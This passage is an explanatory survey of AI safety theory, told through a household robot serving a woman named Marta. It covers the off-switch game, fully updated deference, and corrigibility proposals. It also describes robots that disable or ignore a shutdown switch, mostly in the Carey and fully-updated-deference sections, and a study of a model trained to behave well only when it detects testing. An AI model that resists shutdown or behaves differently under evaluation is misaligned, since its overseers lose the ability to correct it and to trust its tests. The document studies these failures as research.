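The conclusion still holds, and it follows in a few steps from Karbasi and colleagues' argument. Suppose a safe generator worked for every pair of lists. We could then use it to test whether a candidate *C* contains anything Marta doesn't accept. We first replace each act with infinitely many numbered copies, so that the part of *C* outside her set is either empty or infinite. We then present the acts in *C* as the useful ones and her acceptable acts as the "harmful" ones. If *C* lies inside her set, the generator must eventually report that nothing is safe; otherwise,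 it must keep producing acts. The generator would therefore be a detector for every countable list, and we could use that detector to build a learner that identifies every countable class, which is impossible.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also prove directly that safe generation can fail, even when the learner can query an oracle to check whether one set has any members outside another. In that proof, nothing is safe in the end, and the learner fails because it keeps making proposals. Another short derivation shows that a robot can also fail when infinitely many acts are safe.

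Suppose there are infinitely many errands and infinitely many repairs. Marta finds every repair useful, and either finitely many errands or all of them. She forbids either finitely many repairs or all of them. She begins by naming repairs as useful. She may have no more useful errands or forbidden repairs to name, so the robot must eventually propose a repair she hasn't yet forbidden. Each time it does, she names one more errand as useful and forbids the next repair on her list. If this continues forever, every repair is forbidden and every errand is useful and safe, yet the robot has proposed repairs infinitely often.

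A further difficulty can arise even when a program has complete descriptions of both sets. Anastasopoulos and colleagues point out that no program can decide whether *K* ∖ *H* is empty. If that were the only obstacle, a program could still succeed in the limit by outputting "nothing is safe" until it found a safe act. But it must also detect when the safe acts will run out. Suppose a job works through the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, and act *n* is safe if and only if the job finishes an input at step *n*. There are then infinitely many safe acts exactly when the job finishes every input, which no program can decide even in the limit.

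The robot can solve this problem in some cases. For instance, when Marta forbids only finitely many useful acts, as with her list of three, it can generate useful acts as before and avoid everything she has forbidden so far.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also prove that safe generation is possible if every candidate for *K* has infinitely many members outside every candidate for *H*. Their method combines the smallest suitable guess about what is useful with the largest about what is harmful. There may be no largest harmful candidate, but the robot can use the first one on the list that fits Marta's prohibitions. Any earlier candidate that lacks a forbidden act eventually drops out, so the first one left eventually contains everything she forbids. An overly large guess is damaging when the robot has to identify a set from a text, but here it only makes the robot avoid more acts than necessary.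 The errands and repairs don't meet the condition, because if only finitely many errands are useful and every repair is forbidden, only finitely many acts are safe.

### The price of staying acceptable

A generator can avoid every invalid output by producing very little. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, mention a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model". They prove that, for most collections of languages, a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time, cannot learn from random valid examples both to avoid invalid outputs and to cover the whole language. With examples of invalid strings as well, it becomes possible to do both for every countable collection.

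Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may likewise generate strings from ever thinner parts of the true language. They compare it to people who join a new community, at first say many things that sound wrong there, and become more conservative in what they say over the years.

Later work measures how much of the language a generator covers. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains that these density measures depend on an order that specifies which strings count as early or important. For a household robot, somebody would have to decide which acts are important, and that depends partly on Marta's values.

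A narrow range of actions can also be dangerous. If the only acts the robot still proposes are ways of folding laundry, it will not call a doctor when Marta falls. The robot may also know which acts are acceptable without knowing which is best. Making tea and calling the doctor may both be acceptable, and a robot that has learned only which acts are acceptable has no reason to prefer the call.

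## When a system should stop asking

Marta's robot may never know whether its picture of her values is final, but every day it has to choose between acting on that picture and checking with her first. It would be useless if it asked about everything, but without asking at all it could make a mistake such as selling the piano. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot designed to serve a person does better by leaving a decision to her.

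### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to Marta. It can act immediately without asking her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is clearing out the spare room, which is worth 10 to her with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If she knows which case she is in, she will stop the robot in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

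Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the advantage shrinks as the robot learns, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes. In the last column of the table, Marta gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred.

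| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 8.86 |
| 0.999 | 9.94 | 9.99 | 9.89 |

When the probability of a good outcome is 0.999, asking gains at most 0.05. If interrupting Marta lowers the payoff by 0.1, the robot should stop asking once the probability of a bad outcome falls below 0.002. If she errs one time in a hundred, the robot does better at 0.999 by acting without asking, even when interrupting her does not lower the payoff. A robot that is certain what she wants has no reason to wait for anyone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the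 robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The robot keeps asking for longer when the stakes are higher. If a mistake had a value of −50,000 instead of −50, acting at a probability of 0.999 would be worth about −40, so the robot would still wait for Marta. This protects her only if the robot's probabilities and stakes are roughly right, and the calculation doesn't check them. The robot that reached odds of a million to one about tea and coffee would have stopped asking just as readily as a robot that was right, even though both its hypotheses were wrong.

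Designers could keep the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. That strengthens its incentive to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many options.

### Fully updated deference

In the game, Marta's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it had other sources, the robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Suppose a week of watching Marta would reveal whether she wants the room cleared. Disabling the switch, watching her, and clearing the room only if she wants it cleared is worth 9, while letting her decide is worth 8.86 if she errs one time in a hundred. So the robot gains by disabling the switch while it is still unsure, because it expects to be sure later.

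This is one form of the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research programme of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Uncertainty gives a robot reason to defer only while the person can tell it something it can't learn more easily elsewhere. Once the robot expects to learn nothing more, it can average over its remaining uncertainty and treat the average as a known reward function. For example, if the robot gave equal weight to Marta's outdoor and homely functions, an hour at home would be worth 4 on average and an hour at the café 2.5. With the lake path closed, it would plan for her to stay at home, and her objections would matter only if they could still change those weights.

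If the hypothesis class contains Marta's true values and the evidence singles them out, the system does little harm when it stops deferring to her. It becomes dangerous if every hypothesis in the class shares the same mistake. The 2022 essay describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such a system could study every protest carefully and still learn only which colour people prefer.

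People most need an off switch when the system's class of hypotheses is wrong, but that is when uncertainty about human values fails as a reason for the system to respect the switch. A defender of the approach can fairly blame the class of hypotheses rather than the uncertainty, since a system that was certain from the start would be no safer.

### Errors outside the robot's doubt

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) uses small games to show how a single programming error can have this effect. A person's values depend on a parameter *θ*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and which the robot doesn't know. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52*θ*, so either 2 or −50. In one game in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52*θ*.

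The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about *θ*, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and *θ* is 1, so the person loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game across all games, while the most she can win in any game is 2. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the command.

If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. This earns her 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid situations in which the command works if it can. The programmers could reward it for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a working robot shut down. They could instead match the reward to what the robot would otherwise expect to earn. Then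 the outcome depends on whether avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off or slightly better off, for example because it can use the button for spare parts.

Using the wrong features in the robot's model can cause similar trouble. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and may disobey them. If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes errs, the best such robot does better than one that always obeys. It becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If the model is missing features, the robot obeys less than it should, and she may be better off with one that always obeys. If the model has irrelevant extra features, the robot obeys more than it needs to but still learns her preferences.

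A system can disobey an order because its model lacks a feature that matters to the person. Suppose three roads take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and Marta orders the car to take the 30-minute one because it follows the river. If the car's model includes only time, it can represent a preference for the fastest or the slowest road, but not for the middle one, whatever weight it gives to time, so it will treat her order as a mistake.

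Milli and colleagues propose a test for this. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had fitted its weights to that order alone. If its model is adequate, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the model probably lacks something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse.

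Carey points out that a robot with another kind of error can also pass the test. Suppose the robot can't distinguish two actions, treats them as one, and always performs the worse of the two. It predicts every order perfectly. If the better action is shutting down, the robot passes the test and then ignores shutdown commands permanently.

### Wider classes and separate rules

In the simulations, robots given too many features did better than robots given too few, which suggests making the hypothesis class as wide as possible. A wider class is more likely to contain the truth, and it gives the robot more ways to explain an objection. But Carey notes that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so designers need approximations, which introduce their own errors. Even the widest class would not let the robot infer from behaviour alone whether Marta likes the lake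 or hates it and plans badly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the premise that people's interventions carry information about their values as an engineering commitment. It conjectures that systems usually behave as if their goals were settled, but acknowledges Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference could make deference stable.

Other researchers want deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a system that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts changes to that goal.

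*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments, no system that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all the usual criteria for accepting correction. It proposes several reward functions in a strict order of priority, where each one matters only when options tie on those above it. The robot would first compare its options by whether they respect the off switch, and consider usefulness only among those that tie. However confident it became about the spare room, the 9.94 from clearing it could never justify disabling the switch. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that a framework of this kind by Nayebi does not require uncertainty about preferences.

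*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also ranks shutdown above everything else, but it argues that a system must represent uncertainty in order to defer. These two ideas are compatible because asking permission is different from obeying a command to stop. The off-switch game combines asking and obeying because its robot can avoid asking only by bypassing the switch. A household robot could tidy the kitchen without asking and still stop when Marta tells it to. Its uncertainty would determine how often it asks, and a fixed rule would make it stop on command.

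The fixed rule has drawbacks. The robot must obey even if Marta stops it by mistake while it is calling a doctor. The rule also leaves open whether the robot may influence her so that she never wants to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates tolerating shutdown from further requirements, such as repairing broken safety measures and not manipulating people. A switch is also useful only to someone who notices the problem in time, so if the robot can sell the piano in a minute, it has to ask first.

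Even a strict ranking has to work inside a system that may contain other errors. Carey's preferred safeguard is a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers can verify separately. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove the module, even if the system's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

### Asking when an action may be unsafe

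A robot can decide which questions to ask before it has settled what Marta values, by asking when it doesn't know that a particular action is safe. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an algorithm for this. The guarantee that commenters raised in the discussion of asymptotic safety is based on that algorithm.

Kosoy calls a state a trap if entering it permanently destroys value. Suppose that in one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 on every step, while action *b* leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. A robot with no other information can't do well in both worlds, because it can learn which action leads to the trap only by trying one.

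In the algorithm, each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how a human adviser behaves. The robot picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each step, it checks whether any hypothesis it hasn't discarded implies that the adviser would never take that step. If one does, the robot lets the adviser choose. It discards a hypothesis when its probability falls below a threshold, which is lower for a robot that plans further ahead. So as long as any remaining hypothesis implies that Marta would never sell the piano, the robot leaves that decision to her.

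Delegation becomes rare as the planning horizon grows, because a 10,000-fold longer horizon raises the bound on the number of delegations only about tenfold. But the guarantee requires a safe adviser and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. The hypotheses all share one reward function, which the designers supply. The robot learns only about the world and its adviser, so the theorem would need to be extended to cover a robot that was unsure what Marta values. A commenter on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* suggests judging safety by what the adviser believes. The robot would then do as well as possible according to Marta's beliefs, but it would share her mistakes about what is safe.

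Kosoy's method also assumes finitely many states, but a real household never returns to exactly the same one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many. Their robot asks a mentor what to do when a situation is unlike those it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. They prove that both the rate of questions and the average shortfall from the mentor's performance approach zero as the time horizon grows, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

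The convergence can be extremely slow. If situations vary in *n* dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over *T* steps grows like

*T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2).

With ten dimensions, the horizon has to become about four million times longer before the bound on the average shortfall halves.

This robot never has to establish that its picture of Marta's values is final. It may always have another question to ask, but the questions become rarer. When it asks depends on the designers' measure of similarity. If the robot has sold two old wardrobes with Marta's approval, and the measure compares objects only by size, age and how often she uses them, the piano may count as similar to the wardrobes, and the robot will then sell it without asking.

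### Testing the robot from outside

Marta might prefer to have someone test the robot before she lets it stop asking. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a test to a driving test and ask how few questions it needs. They call a robot's policy *ε*-aligned if, from every state *s*,

*V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε,*

where *V(s)* is the value of the robot's policy by the human's reward function and *V\*(s)* is the value of the best policy.

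In one example, a robot has to cross a small island. Its reward is +50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to verify exact alignment: whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and whether it prefers ordinary squares to water. Any reward function consistent with the right answers to both leads to the right behaviour on this island.

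The proof assumes that the robot always acts optimally for some reward function, that this function is a weighted sum of features the tester also uses, and that the robot's answers reflect this function. These assumptions make certainty possible after a finite test, just as the earlier assumption that every customer forbids exactly three acts did. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might choose differently the next time it is in the same state.

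Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share states and a human reward function. But the tester has to construct the two test environments and see the robot's whole optimal policy in each.

The exact tests also require the tester to know the human's reward function, but if Marta could write hers down, the robot would not have needed to infer it. Brown and colleagues therefore build other tests from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. In a driving simulation with artificial preferences, the best of these tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72 per cent accurate.

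A robot may also behave differently when someone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems whose behaviour can depend on anything correlated with being tested, such as the style of the questions. Its theorem states that passing a finite behavioural test shows only that such a system belongs to the group of systems that behave acceptably under that test, some of which may behave badly elsewhere. For example, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt made clear that it was a test and to behave differently when the prompt only implied it.

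The theorem also assumes that, for any system under consideration, another could behave identically during the test and differently outside it. That assumption alone explains much of the result. Marta's robot similarly couldn't distinguish her from Olga, who forbade one more act but had not yet named it. A system that is sensitive to testing poses a further problem, because it may later respond differently even to a request that was in the test. Brown and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming that the robot has one stable reward function and reports it truthfully. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither establishes how closely real systems meet those assumptions. Santos-Grueiro stresses that behavioural tests remain essential for finding failures.

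An outside test can therefore provide the missing certificate only if the tester has reliable access to Marta's values and good reasons to accept the assumptions about the robot. Even then, the certificate covers only the values she had when she took part.

### Checking a program against a known rule

Several papers from 2026 prove that no general method can certify AI systems as safe, but they address a different problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides which may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly, including one that a program must never open a certain safe.

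If a program opens the safe, the gatekeeper can confirm this by running it. But a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe only if it finds one. This program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle proves that no sound method of checking finite evidence can clear every program that keeps the safe closed. The proof relies on the halting problem, as did the earlier result that every certifier leaves infinitely many answers unconfirmed. If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every request, no such method can clear every program that complies or confirm every violation.

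Pérez-Acle calls this obstacle "computational, not informational". The robot that has heard only part of Marta's list has an informational problem, because it doesn't yet know the rule. But even a complete list would not show that the robot's program obeys the rule.

The theorem still allows the gatekeeper to approve a limited set of programs it can check and refuse the rest. If each program has a time limit, the gatekeeper can check every rule, although for some programs the check takes about as long as running them to the limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases came from deliberately awkward programs and were not typical.

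*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can't be both fully general and lastingly certifiable as safe. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because even without a method that works for every system, engineers may be able to prove something about one they have designed to make the proof possible. They might, for example, prove that Marta's robot can never rewrite its shutdown module, even though they can't predict what else it will learn.
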